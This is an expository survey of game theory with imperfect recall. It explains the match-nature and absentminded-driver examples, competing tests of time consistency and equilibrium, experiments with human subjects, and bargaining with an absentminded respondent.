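A player in a machine game chooses what to remember, and can switch to a machine with an extra state if new information turns out to matter. In an ordinary extensive game, the rules determine what the player forgets. A change of plan may then require the player to remember something the rules make them forget, so we have to work out which changes the player could carry out before we compare payoffs.

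### A move the player sees and then forgets

Piccione and Rubinstein give an example that Halpern and Pass call the match-nature game. Chance moves left or right with equal probability, and the player sees the move. The player can stop, for a payoff of 2, or continue. A player who continues forgets what chance did and must call "left" or "right". If chance moved left, the payoff is 3 for calling "left" and −6 for calling "right". If chance moved right, the payoff is −2 for calling "left" and 4 for calling "right".

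The player has one information set for each chance move and a third for the call. The third contains two points, because the call can follow either move.

| Plan | Payoff if chance moves left | Payoff if chance moves right | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan R: continue only after right, call right | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Plan L: continue only after left, call left | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Always stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
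| Always continue, call left | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Always continue, call right | −6 | 4 | −1 |

Two other plans continue after only one of the moves and then make the wrong call. These plans are worth 0 and −2. Randomizing does not help either. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that if no play passes through the same information set twice, some plan without randomization does at least as well as any behavioral strategy. Plan R is therefore the best choice before play.

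Suppose the player has chosen plan R and chance moves left. Stopping earns 2, but continuing and calling left would earn 3, so the player wants to switch. Choosing plan L from the start creates the same problem when chance moves right. Plan L then earns 2 by stopping, but continuing and calling right would earn 4.

No strategy passes the ex post test in this game. To pass, a strategy would have to call left for certain after a left move and right for certain after a right move. It can't do both because the two calls belong to one information set. For the same reason, the game has no sequential equilibrium if we apply Kreps and Wilson's definition unchanged.

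### Why the switch is not a strategy

Suppose the player could follow plan R after a right move and still switch after a left one. The payoff would be 3 or 4, averaging 3.5, which is more than any plan in the table yields. But the player would be calling left at one point of an information set and right at the other, so this combination is not a strategy of the game.

A real strategy that makes the switch must also call left after a right move. Switching gains 1 when chance moves left and loses 6 when it moves right, so the expected payoff falls by 2.5, from 3 to 0.5. The ex post test at the first point includes only the gain.

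Battigalli doubts that a player can plan a later deviation without any sign that the plan has changed, and proposes a narrower test. The player may change the present action, and also later actions at information sets that the original plan never reaches, because arriving at one of those would show that the plan had changed.

Under this test, a player with plan R who continues after a left move will still call right, because plan R sometimes reaches the call. Continuing would therefore earn −6 instead of the 2 from stopping, so plan R passes. The plan of always stopping never reaches the call, so the player can decide to continue and call left, and the plan fails. Battigalli finds that every optimal plan passes, but so do some inferior ones. Plan L, for example, passes because continuing after a right move would lead to a call of left and a payoff of −2.

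In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein accept Battigalli's test for a team whose members cannot pass on what they know. But they point out that a person who can't pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. In their example, an officer who can see the battlefield may be unable to describe the enemy's position to an artillery officer who can't see it, yet still be able to send word to open fire. Likewise, someone may forget a long report but remember the conclusion drawn from it.

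This is a fair description of many real cases, but it changes the match-nature game, where the order carries as much information as the report. A player who remembers deciding to call left, and who would have decided this only after a left move, knows that chance moved left.

### What the player has to remember

Suppose the player switches from plan R after a left move, continues, and then forgets having switched. At the call, the player follows plan R, calls right and gets −6. The switch lowers the payoff by 8 instead of raising it by 1. The switch is worth making only if the player will remember it, and a player who remembers it can tell the two calling points apart.

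According to Halpern and Pass, Halpern (1997), in *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*, concluded from this that if players always know which strategy they are using and are free to change it, the information sets no longer describe what they know. A player can be using different strategies at two points in the same information set and know that they differ. Halpern proposed a richer model, in which each player has a local state that can record the current strategy and any changes to it.

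On this view, a player who can switch strategies and remember the switch is playing a different game from the one in the tree. Halpern and Pass agree, and they separately analyse games with an explicit chance to reconsider. They find that most of the difficulty disappears in machine games, because a new machine has its own information sets.

Even following the original plan can require memory. With perfect recall, a player who forgot the plan could work out the best strategy again at each information set and follow it. Working it out again also succeeds in the match-nature game, because plan R is the only best plan, but it can fail when two plans tie.

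Halpern and Pass show this by changing the payoffs after a right move to −6 for calling left and 3 for calling right, which makes the two sides of the tree mirror images. Plans L and R now both have an expected payoff of 2.5. A player who continues and then forgets which plan they were following can only guess the call, and averages −1.5. Such a player does better to stop after either move and take 2. To get 2.5, the player must remember which plan they chose, even though both plans had the same expected payoff when they chose it.

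For their ex ante test, Halpern and Pass therefore assume that players remember throughout the game the strategy they committed to at the start.

### Which information sets come after a point

To apply this test at an information set, we need to know which later actions a change there can include. Halpern and Pass say that an information set Y comes after an information set X if every point in Y comes after some point in X in the tree. They write [b, X, b′] for the strategy that follows b′ at X and at every information set after X, and follows b everywhere else. The result is always a strategy because it follows either b or b′ throughout each information set.

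In the match-nature game, let X be the information set after a left move. Only one of the two calling points follows X, so the call does not count as coming after X. At X, the player can therefore change only "stop" to "continue", which leads to a call of right and a payoff of −6, so plan R passes there. It also passes at the other two information sets, where the player expects 4 and any change would give 2 or −2.

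The rule is only as strict as it has to be. Halpern and Pass prove that if switching from b to b′ as soon as play reaches X produces a genuine strategy, then that strategy is [b, X, b′]. With perfect recall, switching this way always produces a genuine strategy, so the definition gives the usual test.

### Bad plans that pass

Plan L, which is worth only 2.5, passes as well:

- After a left move, stopping would earn 2 instead of 3.
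- After a right move, continuing would lead to a call of left and earn −2 instead of 2.
- At the call, which plan L reaches only after a left move, calling right would earn −6 instead of 3.

The player could reach plan R only by changing the actions at all three information sets at once, and none of these sets comes before both of the others.

An even worse plan passes if we allow randomization. Suppose the player always stops, but would toss a fair coin if they had to make the call. Continuing would earn −1.5 on average after a left move and 1 after a right move, so the player prefers to stop after either. The player never reaches the call under this plan, so their beliefs there depend on the pattern of errors. If the player is more likely to continue by mistake after a right move than after a left move, by a ratio of three to two, then both calls are worth 0 and the coin toss is optimal.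 This plan is worth 2, which is 1 less than plan R.

As with the clerk and her stamps, both plans would fail at an information set placed before chance moves. Halpern and Pass recommend adding such a set if the modeller wants to represent planning explicitly, but they also give a test that works without it.

### Testing several information sets together

Halpern and Pass's solution is to let the player change strategy at a collection of information sets. An information set comes after the collection if each of its points comes after a point in one of the collection's information sets. The player has beliefs about where play first enters the collection, and the strategy must be optimal given those beliefs. Halpern and Pass call the strategies and beliefs a sequential equilibrium if they meet this condition for every player and every collection.

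If we treat the two information sets that follow chance's move as one collection, the player can now change all three actions, because both calling points come after it. Every play enters this collection, so the test is the same as comparing whole plans before play. Plan L and the plan of always stopping both fail, because plan R is worth more.

Plan R passes the test for every collection of information sets. Play under R reaches each of these sets with positive probability, so an improvement at any collection would also raise the expected payoff before play. No such improvement exists, because R's expected payoff is already 3, the highest any strategy can achieve.

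One of the collections always contains all of a player's information sets, so every sequential equilibrium in this sense is a Nash equilibrium. With perfect recall, the extra tests make no difference, because a player who gains by changing strategy at a collection also gains by changing strategy at one of the information sets in that collection.

Halpern and Pass also prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium, using a method that Selten introduced for games of perfect recall:

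1. Require players to take every action with at least some small probability, so that play can reach every information set.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of this restricted game.
3. Check that no permitted change at any collection helps. Such a change leaves the other branches alone, so a gain there would also be a gain before play, which is impossible in a Nash equilibrium.
4. Let the required probabilities shrink to zero. Some sequence of these equilibria converges, and its limit passes the test.

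### Why players must be able to randomize before play

The second step can fail if players may randomize only as they go. Hillas and Kvasov illustrate this in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall* with a game adapted from one by Harold Kuhn. Chance picks Alice or Bob with equal probability. That player can stay, or leave and pay the other 1. If the player stays, Alice, who doesn't know which of them was picked, decides whether that player wins 2 from the other or loses 2 to the other.

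Alice has two sensible plans. She can stay and let the player who stayed win, or leave and make the player who stayed lose. In equilibrium, she chooses the first plan with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4, while Bob stays with probability 3/4. Alice then earns 3/8 on average.

To do this, she has to match her two actions. If she randomizes separately at each information set, she will sometimes stay and then make the player who stayed lose, and she may be that player. The most she can guarantee this way is 0, and the game has no equilibrium in behavioral strategies. Halpern and Pass therefore let players choose at random among behavioral strategies before the game begins.

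Alice must also remember which plan she picked, because her beliefs depend on it. When she makes the final decision under the first plan, the probability that she is the one who stayed is 4/7. Under the second plan, Bob must be the one who stayed. With perfect recall, a player's own strategy would not affect beliefs at an information set in this way.

### One action at a time is no longer enough

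If a player has perfect recall, modellers can show that a strategy is optimal at every information set just by checking that the player cannot gain by changing one action while keeping all the others. This is the one-step deviation principle, and it fails when players forget.

Halpern and Pass show this by adding an initial move to the match-nature game where the player's only option is to continue. The player can now plan everything from that point, so plan R is the only equilibrium. But plan L still passes when its actions are checked one at a time.

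In an example by Hillas and Kvasov, the failure lets a threat survive. Alice can take an outside option that pays her 2 and Bob 6. If she declines it, Bob chooses up or down, forgets his choice, and then chooses left or right. Each player gets 4 if he chooses up and left, 1 if he chooses down and right, and 0 for any other combination.

Suppose Bob plans down and right. Alice then takes the outside option, because letting Bob play would give her only 1. If we check one action at a time, Bob's plan looks optimal, because changing only down to up or only right to left would give him 0. But changing both would give him 4, so at his first move he would choose up and left. Alice, foreseeing this, should let him play. Bob's poor plan benefits him only because it keeps Alice out, which gives him 6.

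If Bob remembered his first choice, checking single actions would be enough. He could plan to choose left after up, and then his first choice would be between payoffs of 4 and 1. When he forgets, each of his actions is a good reply to the other, so he can improve the plan only by changing both together. Halpern and Pass's test allows him to change both at his first information set because his second information set comes after it.

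The ex ante and ex post tests agree even though Bob forgets. Up and left is his best strategy whether he plans before the game or at his first move, and it is still best when he makes the second choice. Piccione and Rubinstein give a general condition for a single decision maker who never passes through the same information set twice. For every two points in one information set whose paths separate at a chance move, the player must have passed through the same information sets on both paths. If this condition holds, a strategy is optimal before play if and only if it is time consistent.

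Bob meets the condition because his paths separate at his own choice. The match-nature player fails it because the paths separate at a chance move that the player saw and then forgot. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) reports the same equivalence for games with A-loss recall, in which players lose information only by forgetting their own actions.

### How far two definitions agree

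Hillas and Kvasov developed their own test at about the same time as Halpern and Pass. They also examine collections of information sets, but they allow changes only at the sets in the collection, not at later ones, so they don't have to define "after". A modeller who wants to include later sets can add them to the collection. Halpern and Pass state that the two definitions are equivalent when no play passes through the same information set twice.

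A plan can pass both tests even if the player would abandon it on reaching a certain point. In another of Hillas and Kvasov's examples, Alice takes a direct route or a detour. After a detour, Bob can end the game, which gives each player 1, or let it go on. Bob chooses up or down if Alice took the direct route or if he let the game go on after a detour, but he doesn't know which of these happened. On the direct route, both players get 2 for up and 0 for down. After a detour, both get 0 for up and 3 for down.

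Suppose Alice takes the direct route and Bob plans to choose up, and to end the game if she makes a detour. Both get 2. If Alice did make a detour, Bob would want to let the game go on and choose down, which would give him 3 instead of 1. She would then prefer the detour as well.

Hillas and Kvasov nevertheless regard the original pair of strategies as reasonable. Bob may consider changing both of his actions, but he must then consider how play entered the collection that contains them. Since Alice's planned move leads straight into it, he should still expect the direct route, where choosing down would lower his payoff from 2 to 0. This is the match-nature problem again, with Alice in place of chance. Bob could gain from the change after a detour only by remembering something that he forgets under the rules. If he could remember it, ending the game would be an empty threat.

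The definitions can differ when a play may reach the same information set more than once, as in the absentminded driver's game. Halpern and Pass describe a one-player game that starts at a fork. Going left ends the game with a payoff of 2. Going right leads to a rest stop, where the player can quit with a payoff of 1 or drive on to a second fork that looks the same as the first. There, going left gives a payoff of 0 and going right gives 1.5.

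Going left at forks is best, and a player who does so never sees the rest stop. The two definitions disagree about what the player should plan to do there. For Halpern and Pass, a player at the rest stop must have turned right by mistake and will follow the plan from now on. The player would then go left at the next fork and get 0, so it is better to quit and get 1.

As Halpern and Pass understand a later manuscript by Hillas and Kvasov, the player there would take arriving at the rest stop as evidence of which strategy is in use. Only someone who goes right at forks gets to the rest stop, so the player expects to go right again and earn 1.5, and should drive on. Halpern and Pass's own player instead trusts the memory of the plan and treats the arrival as a slip. Each definition rejects the plan that the other accepts, although both plans earn 2.

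## Testing a player who cannot tell how far the game has gone

The players in the last section forgot what they had seen or done, but most of them knew which decision they were facing. An absentminded player may not know whether the same decision has already come up. In the best-known example, from Piccione and Rubinstein, a driver in a bar plans his trip home. The highway has two exits that look alike. The first leads to a dangerous area, with a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. At an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one, so both exits are in the same information set.

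### The plan made in the bar

The driver can't get home by always doing the same thing. Always exiting gives him 0 and never exiting gives him 1. If he tosses a fair coin at each exit, he gets home a quarter of the time and reaches the motel another quarter of the time, so his expected payoff is 1.25.

Let p be the probability that he continues at an exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². Before the trip, he therefore expects

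V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3. The best plan is to exit with probability 1/3, which is worth 4/3.

### The same plan at an exit

Suppose the driver makes the trip many times with this plan. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three-fifths of the exits he reaches are first exits. Whenever he reaches an exit, he therefore assigns probability 3/5 to it being the first.

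Now let him choose a new probability of continuing, q, for this exit and any later one. If this is the first exit, he expects 4q − 3q², as in the bar. If it is the second, he expects 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. His expected payoff is

(3/5)(4q − 3q²) + (2/5)(4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q²

Keeping to q = 2/3 gives him 1.6, but q = 1/3 gives him the maximum, 1.8. He now wants to exit with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. Yet he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit, and his preferences have not changed. If he made this change on every trip, he would average only 1.

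Changing the plan also changes the belief that justified the change. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 reaches the second exit on only one trip in three, so he should believe he is at the first exit with probability 3/4, and he would then want to continue with probability 1/2. The only time-consistent strategy, the one he would never want to revise, is to continue with probability 4/9 and exit with probability 5/9. Judged in the bar, it is worth about 1.19, less than the best plan.

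Piccione and Rubinstein think the conflict is strongest when the driver cannot randomize. He then plans never to exit, so when he reaches an exit, he gives probability 1/2 to its being the first and 1/2 to its being the second. Exiting would earn him 2 on average, and continuing would earn him 1. But if he is a driver who exits, he cannot have passed an exit already, so this one must be the first and he should continue.

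Piccione and Rubinstein trace the problem to two principles of rationality: a person who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless their information or preferences change, and a person should always maximize expected payoff given their current beliefs. These principles never conflict when the person has perfect recall. Whether they conflict for the driver depends on what he should believe at an exit and which of his actions he can change there.

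### Which exit is this?

The belief of 3/5 comes from counting how often the driver is at each exit. Piccione and Rubinstein use this frequency rule, and Battigalli finds it the most compelling of the rules they consider.

Piccione and Rubinstein also consider it reasonable to divide the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits the driver reaches on that trip. Under the driver's plan, one trip in three ends at the first exit and the other two reach both exits. The first exit then gets 1/3 from the trips that end there and half of the remaining 2/3, for a total of 2/3. The conflict remains, because a driver with this belief would want to continue with probability 5/12 instead of the planned 2/3.

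Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern compared the two rules in a reply that Piccione and Rubinstein summarize. Under the frequency rule, the driver values the plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 as soon as he sees an exit. He would then refuse 4/3 to give up the trip, although he would have thought it a fair offer in the bar. The rule that divides each trip's probability equally keeps the value at 4/3. But if the driver learns that he is at the first exit, this rule makes him put the chance of leaving there at 1/2, although his plan is to leave with probability 1/3.

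The equal-division rule can also lose the player money. In an example by Piccione and Rubinstein, chance picks a left or a right road with equal probability. The left road has one stop and the right road has two, and the player cannot tell the three stops apart. At each stop, someone offers a bet that pays $1.10 if the player is on the left road and loses $1 otherwise. The equal-division rule gives the left road probability 1/2, so the player accepts every time. This wins $1.10 on the left road and loses $2 on the right, for an average loss of $0.45. The frequency rule gives the left road probability 1/3, so the player declines.

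*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) gives an example in which the value of a plan justifiably changes even though no news has arrived. Half of all journeys end after one stop. The rest go on to a second stop, and half of those then end at a place where every lottery ticket the passenger holds wins $100. Tickets cost $30 and are on sale at both stops. At the first stop, a ticket wins with probability 1/4, so it loses $5 on average. At the second, it wins with probability 1/2 and gains $20 on average.

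A passenger who cannot tell the stops apart and buys a ticket at each one has an expected gain of −5 + 20/2 = $5. The passenger is therefore right to refuse a ticket before the journey but buy one at every stop. The frequency rule gives this result because it puts the chance of winning at 1/3. The equal-division rule leaves the chance at 1/4, so the passenger buys nothing.

Halpern proposed that the driver should reconsider only on his first visit to the information set. Halpern and Pass's rule for machines, in which a belief is the probability of reaching a point, works the same way. The driver reaches the first exit for certain and the second with probability 2/3. Since he reconsiders only at the first, he faces the same problem as in the bar and arrives at the same answer.

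Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to justify. They suggest that a driver who wants to change his plan might reason that he would have done so at the first opportunity, so this must be the first exit. But if he keeps the plan, he has no such reason to rule out the second exit.

### Changing only the present action

Now suppose the driver keeps the belief of 3/5 but can change only what he does at this exit. If he comes to another, he will follow the original plan.

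- If he exits, he earns 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, for an average of (2/5) · 4 = 1.6.
- If he continues from the first exit, he expects (2/3) · 1 + (1/3) · 4 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. The average is (3/5) · 2 + (2/5) · 1 = 1.6.

Both actions give him the same payoff, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. This check is called the modified multiselves test because it treats the player as several "selves", each of whom controls one action and takes the others' actions as given.

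The tie is not a coincidence. Suppose the driver could use different probabilities of continuing at the two exits, p₁ and p₂. His payoff before the trip would be p₁(4 − 3p₂). If both start at p, raising p₁ alone changes this payoff at the rate 4 − 3p, and raising p₂ alone changes it at the rate −3p. In the bar he has to change both together, at the combined rate 4 − 6p. At an exit, the frequency rule gives the first exit probability 1/(1 + p), so continuing gains

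(1/(1 + p)) · (4 − 3p) + (p/(1 + p)) · (−3) = (4 − 6p)/(1 + p)

more than exiting. The gain at an exit is therefore the slope of V(p) divided by the average number of exits per trip. At the best plan, the slope is zero and so is the gain.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal strategy of a lone decision maker passes this test. Their proof relies on the frequency rule. With the equal-division belief of 2/3, exiting would yield 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so the driver's plan would fail the test.

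The result also requires that each decision point belong to only one information set. This requirement fails, for example, if a driver recognizes the first exit when he is there but is unsure at the second which one he has reached. Board relaxes the requirement in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and constructs a case in which a strategy that is optimal before play fails the test.

### Can the driver control what he does later?

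Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is "no paradox or inconsistency". They call a plan action-optimal if it passes the modified multiselves test, and hold that this is the right test to apply at an exit. In the passages that Piccione and Rubinstein quote, Aumann, Hart and Perry base their argument on two premises: at one exit, the driver can determine only what he does there, and he knows that "whatever reasoning obtains at one must obtain also at the other". If he settles on a new probability at one exit, he will have forgotten it by the next, so he can coordinate his actions only in the bar.

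Piccione and Rubinstein accept these premises as plausible but deny that they are the only way to understand the problem. They argue that because the circumstances at the two exits are identical, a driver who changes his action at one has reason to expect the same change at the other. Under the second premise itself, he reasons the same way at both. In another reply, Barton Lipman describes a driver who assumes that whatever strategy he picks now will also apply at any later exit. That driver's only consistent plan is to exit with probability 5/9.

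Piccione and Rubinstein describe a mechanism that would let the driver control his action at a later exit, which Aumann and his co-authors thought would take wizardry. At each exit, the driver runs a program that computes the rational probability of continuing. Before acting on the result, he can type Y to accept it or N to replace the program with one that will continue with probability q here and at any later exit. Suppose the program computes 2/3 and the alternative is q = 1/3. A driver who believes he would have typed Y at an earlier exit assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit. He then expects a payoff of 1.8 from typing N and 1.6 from typing Y.

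This lets the driver control his later actions, but it also changes what he can infer. After he types N, the new program runs by itself and offers no further choice. A driver who always types N therefore sees the choice only at the first exit, where N is worth 1 and Y is worth at least 4/3, so he would rather type Y. A driver who always types Y would rather type N. The mechanism shows that a revision could bind the driver later by ordinary causal means, but not that revising is a stable policy.

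Itzhak Gilboa avoids the question by changing the model. He argues that no information set should contain two decision points on the same path, and replaces the driver with two agents who both receive the driver's payoff. Chance decides which agent reaches the first exit, neither knows which exit it is facing, and each takes the other's strategy as given. The only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is for each to exit with probability 1/3. According to *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018), Lipman observed that Gilboa's position and that of Aumann and his co-authors agree in substance.

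Piccione and Rubinstein object that the two-agent game does not match how anyone would think about the drive. The game also has an equilibrium that the driver cannot imitate, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The payoff is 0 if the agent who exits arrives first and 4 otherwise, for an average of 2.

Piccione and Rubinstein mention another solution, to give up maximizing expected payoff at such an information set. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty, the state of the world does not depend on what the person does. But whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first, and therefore on the strategy he is assessing.

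Battigalli's constrained time consistency, the test that plan R passed in the match-nature game, falls between full control and control of a single action. It lets the player change later actions only at information sets that the original plan never reaches. The driver has only one information set, and his plan reaches it, so for him this test is the same as the modified multiselves test.

Battigalli defends the restriction on the grounds that a plan not only gives instructions but also coordinates what the player expects at different information sets. On this view, a player who uses the plan to form beliefs about the past should also expect to follow it in the future wherever nothing will reveal a change.

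### A bad plan can pass

A plan can pass the modified multiselves test without being optimal. Suppose the first exit pays 1, the second pays 0 and the motel pays 2. The best plan is never to exit, which gives the driver 2. But the plan to always exit passes the test. A driver following it knows that any exit he comes to is the first. If he continued, he would expect to leave at the second exit and get 0, so he exits and gets 1.

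The worst possible plan can pass this test. With these payoffs, a driver who continues with probability p expects 1 − p + 2p², which is lowest at p = 1/4, where it is 0.875. Under that plan, he believes he is at the first exit with probability 4/5. Exiting yields (4/5) · 1 = 0.8, and continuing yields (4/5) · (1/4) · 2 + (1/5) · 2 = 0.8. He is indifferent, so he keeps to the plan, even though every other value of p has a higher ex ante payoff. The plan passes because the test depends only on the slope of the ex ante payoff, which is zero at this minimum just as it would be at an interior maximum.

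Changing the action at every visit together would show that both plans are flawed. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to define two kinds of equilibrium, named after two theories from philosophy. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what a person should expect on learning that they have done it, and causal decision theory judges it by what it causes.

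In an EDT equilibrium, no player gains by changing their action at every visit to one information set. A driver who takes this exit treats that as a sign that he takes the other one too. In a CDT equilibrium, no player gains by changing their action at the present visit only. Berker and colleagues characterize CDT equilibria by the same condition on slopes that appeared in the driver's calculation. Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. EDT and CDT equilibria coincide if nobody is absentminded. Nash and EDT equilibria coincide if each player has only one information set.

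With two information sets, an EDT equilibrium can also be inferior. In another example by Piccione and Rubinstein, a player makes the same left-or-right choice up to twice without being able to tell the occasions apart, and then makes a final choice that is distinguishable. Going left all three times pays 1. Going left, then right, then right pays 3, and everything else pays 0. If a and b are the probabilities of going left at the two information sets, the player expects

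a²b + 3a(1 − a)(1 − b)

The best plan is always to go left, for a payoff of 1. Suppose instead that the player goes left half the time at the repeated choice and always goes right at the final one, for a payoff of 0.75. Changing only the probability of going left at the repeated choice can't raise this payoff, and changing only the final choice to left lowers it to 0.25. The plan is therefore an EDT equilibrium, and the player can improve it only by changing what they do at both information sets together.

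The best plan has the opposite problem under full revision. A player who always goes left assigns probability 1/2 to being at each of the two repeated occasions. Going right from now on would earn 0 if this is the first occasion and 3 if it is the second, for an average of 1.5, so the player would want to abandon the plan even though it involves no randomizing.

The table compares the tests for a lone decision maker. The third column refers to the original driver, with payoffs 0, 4 and 1.

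| Test | What the player may change | Exit probability that passes | Does every ex ante optimum pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time consistency | The present action and all later ones | 5/9 | No |
| Halpern's first-visit test | The same, but only on the first visit | 1/3 | Yes, in a class of problems that includes the driver's |
| Modified multiselves test, or CDT equilibrium | The present action only | 1/3 | Yes |
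| Constrained time consistency | The present action, and actions at information sets the plan never reaches | 1/3 | Yes |
| EDT equilibrium | The action at every visit to one information set | 1/3 | Yes |

### Equilibria between absentminded players

Some games with several players have an equilibrium only under a test that allows one change at a time. Lambert and colleagues show this with a driver fleeing a policeman. The policeman waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the second. A driver who takes the second exit is always caught because there is a camera there. The driver gets 1 and the policeman −1 if the driver escapes, and both get 0 otherwise.

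If the driver continues with probability p and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q, the driver escapes with probability

p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This curve bends upwards as a function of p, so the driver always does best at an extreme value of p, either always exiting or never exiting. The policeman would then wait in the right place, and the driver would want to switch, so no pair of behavioral strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

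Lambert and colleagues restore existence by letting each player reconsider only the present action. They adapt four standard solutions in this way:

- In a multiselves agent equilibrium, no player gains by changing one action at an information set that play reaches, given beliefs from the frequency rule.
- A multiselves sequential equilibrium extends this to information sets off the path, using strategies that give every action positive probability and approach the equilibrium.
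- A multiselves perfect equilibrium is a limit of agent equilibria in games where players must take every action with some small probability.
- A multiselves Nash equilibrium lies between the agent and sequential versions. Its inventors concede that the definition is somewhat contrived.

Every finite game has an equilibrium of each kind. Every perfect equilibrium is sequential, every sequential equilibrium is Nash, and every Nash equilibrium is an agent equilibrium, but none of the reverse implications holds. In games with perfect recall, these definitions reduce to the standard ones.

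The existence proof develops Gilboa's idea. It gives each information set one agent for each time play can visit it. Chance assigns these agents to the visits, and they don't learn the assignment. Each agent moves at most once, so the new game has perfect recall. The agents at each information set are also symmetric, so the game has an equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy. These shared strategies form an equilibrium of the original game.

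For a lone decision maker, every ex ante optimal strategy is a multiselves agent equilibrium. It may fail to be a multiselves sequential equilibrium, which also tests unreached points, because it may prescribe something foolish at one of them. But Battigalli proves that some strategy with the same behaviour at every point the optimal strategy reaches is a multiselves sequential equilibrium.

In the chase, the driver continues with probability 0.62 in equilibrium and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.45. Against this policeman, the driver escapes 38% of the time. Always taking the first exit would raise this to 55%, and never exiting would raise it to 45%. Of all the probabilities with which the driver could continue, 0.62 gives the lowest chance of escape against this policeman. It is still an equilibrium strategy because the driver cannot improve on it by changing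 one action at a time.

This equilibrium therefore describes only players who cannot choose a plan in advance. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions are less relevant when players have more control over future actions. If players can randomize over whole plans before the game, an ordinary Nash equilibrium exists.

### Drivers in the laboratory

To test the driver's problem on people, experimenters have to make them forget whether they have already decided. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argue that standard methods cannot do this. They instead tested Gilboa's two-agent version, in which two people share a payoff and each decides at one exit without knowing which exit it is. When the experimenters randomly formed new pairs each time, behaviour came close to the equilibrium that matches the plan made in the bar. According to Deck and Sarangi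 (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, pairs that stayed together learned to have one person exit and the other continue.

Deck and Sarangi set out to make individuals forget their choices. They gave 54 students handheld computers, often in busy places such as the student union. Every five seconds, a map appeared with payoffs for the first exit, the second exit and the end of the road. The students chose whether to exit or stay while also matching a letter for ten cents. Each map appeared twice, with the first response applied to the first exit and the second response to the second exit. In a memory test afterwards, the students correctly recognized an average of 7.53 out of 14 maps, when guessing would have given 7.

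One map had payoffs of 1, 5 and 2, each 1 more than the driver's. The best plan is to exit with probability 1/3, while a driver who revises the whole plan would exit with probability 5/9. In the experiment, 65% took the first exit. On a map with payoffs of 2, 5 and 3, the two probabilities are 1/4 and 1/2, and 77% took the first exit.

The students also planned without time pressure, choosing one action for both exits. On the first of these maps, 54% planned to stay on the road but took the first exit when they had to act.

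This fits the prediction that people exit more once they are on the road, but some of the exiting must have another cause. On a map with payoffs of 2, 5 and 4, staying is the best choice whether judged in advance or at an exit, yet 64% took the first exit. The comparison with plans is also uneven, because during play a student could exit on one occasion and stay on the other, which was not possible when planning.

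Later laboratory work removed this unevenness by having participants set a probability of continuing both in advance and at each exit. Participants still chose to exit more often when they were at an exit than when they planned in advance, in all ten sets of payoffs for which the theory predicts this. But they also exited more when they guessed that they were at the second exit, even when the experiment was designed so that they could guess no better than chance. People may depart from their plans partly because they act as if they knew where they were.

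### Bargaining without knowing the deadline

A player who loses track of the game can be harder to threaten. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, Wittbrodt (2026) studies a negotiation with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a proposer offers one of two deals, and a respondent accepts or rejects it. If they reach no agreement by the last round, both get 0. The proposer always knows which round it is, but the respondent does not.

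Suppose there are two rounds, delay does not reduce what either side gets, and each side gets 2 from its favourite deal and 1 from the other. A respondent with perfect recall would accept anything in the last round. The proposer would therefore never concede, and the respondent would get 1.

With an absentminded respondent, there is also an equilibrium with delay. The proposer insists on her favourite deal in the first round and concedes with probability 1/2 in the second. The respondent accepts her favourite deal with probability 1/2 whenever she offers it.

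We can check the respondent's side with the driver's method. The respondent sees this offer in the first round for certain. He sees it in the second with probability 1/4, because he must first reject it and she must then repeat it. So when he sees the offer, he assigns probability 4/5 to being in the first round. Accepting is worth 1. If he rejects in the first round, he expects (1/2) · 2 + (1/2) · (1/2) · 1 = 1.25 from the second. If he rejects in the second, he gets nothing. Rejecting is worth (4/5) · 1.25 = 1, so he is indifferent.

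The proposer is also indifferent between conceding and insisting in the last round, because conceding gives her 1 and insisting gives her 2 half the time. Overall, she expects 1.5 and the respondent expects 1.125, slightly more than he would get with perfect recall. But half of these negotiations go to the second round, and one in eight ends without a deal.

There are also two kinds of equilibrium without delay. In one, the proposer always insists on her favourite deal and the respondent always accepts. In the other, she concedes immediately, because if she insisted, he would take the unexpected offer as a sign that it was still the first round and would therefore reject it.

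Following Aumann, Hart and Perry, Wittbrodt lets the respondent reconsider only the present response. In this game, the equilibria are then exactly those in which the respondent commits in advance to one probability of accepting and uses it in every round. This result is stronger than the general one, since multiselves tests can also accept suboptimal plans.

The equivalence also means that the respondent need not have a poor memory. A bargaining committee may know the date but have a mandate that lists acceptable deals without mentioning deadlines. Its members would then reject a bad offer even at the last minute, and an opponent who knows this may concede.

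This advantage depends on the proposer having only two deals to choose from. If she can divide a sum of money in any proportion, she can offer slightly less than the respondent expects to get by waiting. When waiting is costly and her offers depend only on the round, the players therefore agree immediately and the respondent gets nothing. Delay returns only if waiting costs nothing and her offers can depend on what happened earlier.

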